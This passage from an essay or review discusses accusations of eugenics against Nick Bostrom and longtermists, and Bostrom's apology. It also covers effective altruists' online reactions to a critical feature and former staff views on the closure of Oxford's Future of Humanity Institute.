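Some of its evidence is direct. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children and slowly make the species less intelligent. In 2014 he published a paper arguing that selecting embryos for intelligence over ten rounds could raise IQ by up to 130 points. His colleague Anders Sandberg and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu drew on *The Bell Curve*, a notorious 1994 book on intelligence and race, for a chapter about the social effects of IQ. Other evidence is little more than guilt by association. The podcaster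 Sam Harris promoted the work of one of that book's authors and also praised a book by MacAskill, which is no evidence of MacAskill's views on race.

Much then depends on what "eugenics" means. If any attempt to improve human abilities by selection counts, Bostrom's embryo paper qualifies. If eugenics must involve coercion or racism, Bostrom can point to a statement he largely wrote for the World Transhumanist Association, which condemns the coercion of the old programmes and rejects their racial assumptions. Torres replies that such statements don't match what longtermists write elsewhere, and notes that Savulescu once argued that "moral bioenhancement" should be mandatory. Savulescu's argument is the essay's best example of a coercive proposal, but it doesn't involve race.

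The apology is also hard to judge. Bostrom called the email disgusting and repudiated it, but said that whether genes play any part in differences between groups was outside his expertise. Torres thought this left the racist claim open. Oxford disagreed, at least about Bostrom's own beliefs. Either way, the case for worrying about superintelligence, including Tegmark's analogy of the drowned ants, doesn't depend on Bostrom's views about race.

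### Replies from effective altruists and former staff

Effective altruists were discussing Anthony's feature online the day it appeared. The person who shared it thought it was scathing about the movement and unfair in many places, and expected it to put some readers off the movement. Another wasn't worried, because the article seemed to be a string of loosely related anecdotes that would persuade nobody. A third called it poorly researched and complained that it kept returning to Bankman-Fried when Ord, who lives frugally and gives away much of his salary, was far more typical. This reader wanted a credible British effective altruist to write a balanced rebuttal. One commenter decided not to open the article but guessed that it would quote Torres or Gebru at length.

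These are quick reactions rather than considered replies. The complaint about Bankman-Fried is partly right. One man's fraud is no argument against giving to effective charities or trying to prevent human extinction. But he belongs in a history of the institute. Ough describes a summer when it seemed that every other person in its building, including institute staff, was travelling to and from the Bahamas, where Bankman-Fried was planning his philanthropy. The links between the institute and the two movements are also well documented, so an article that covered all of them was not combining unrelated stories.

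Ough's criticism of a different article comes close to a rebuttal. He mocks The Guardian for the headline "Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher", on the grounds that Musk made only one donation, and for retelling effective altruism's scandals. Anthony's feature had a different headline, and Ough does not mention him.

The former staff who spoke to Ough disagreed about the institute's legacy. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who joined in 2019 and learned of the closure from a university IT worker who wanted his computer back, said he mainly felt grateful. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, thought that a good part of the research was of low quality and perhaps even harmful. She thinks it is a mistake to treat existential risks such as AI, pandemics and climate change separately, because the same institutions and incentives can raise the danger in all of them.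 Ough gives the example of factory farming, which is profitable for a few and makes pandemics more likely for everyone, yet people who work on existential risk tend to focus on better protective equipment. They usually answer that a small institute can't expect quick results from trying to reform a whole economy. That may be true of farming, but Bostrom had far more power to change the institute itself, and Cremer also blamed his autocratic leadership for ignoring signs of trouble there.
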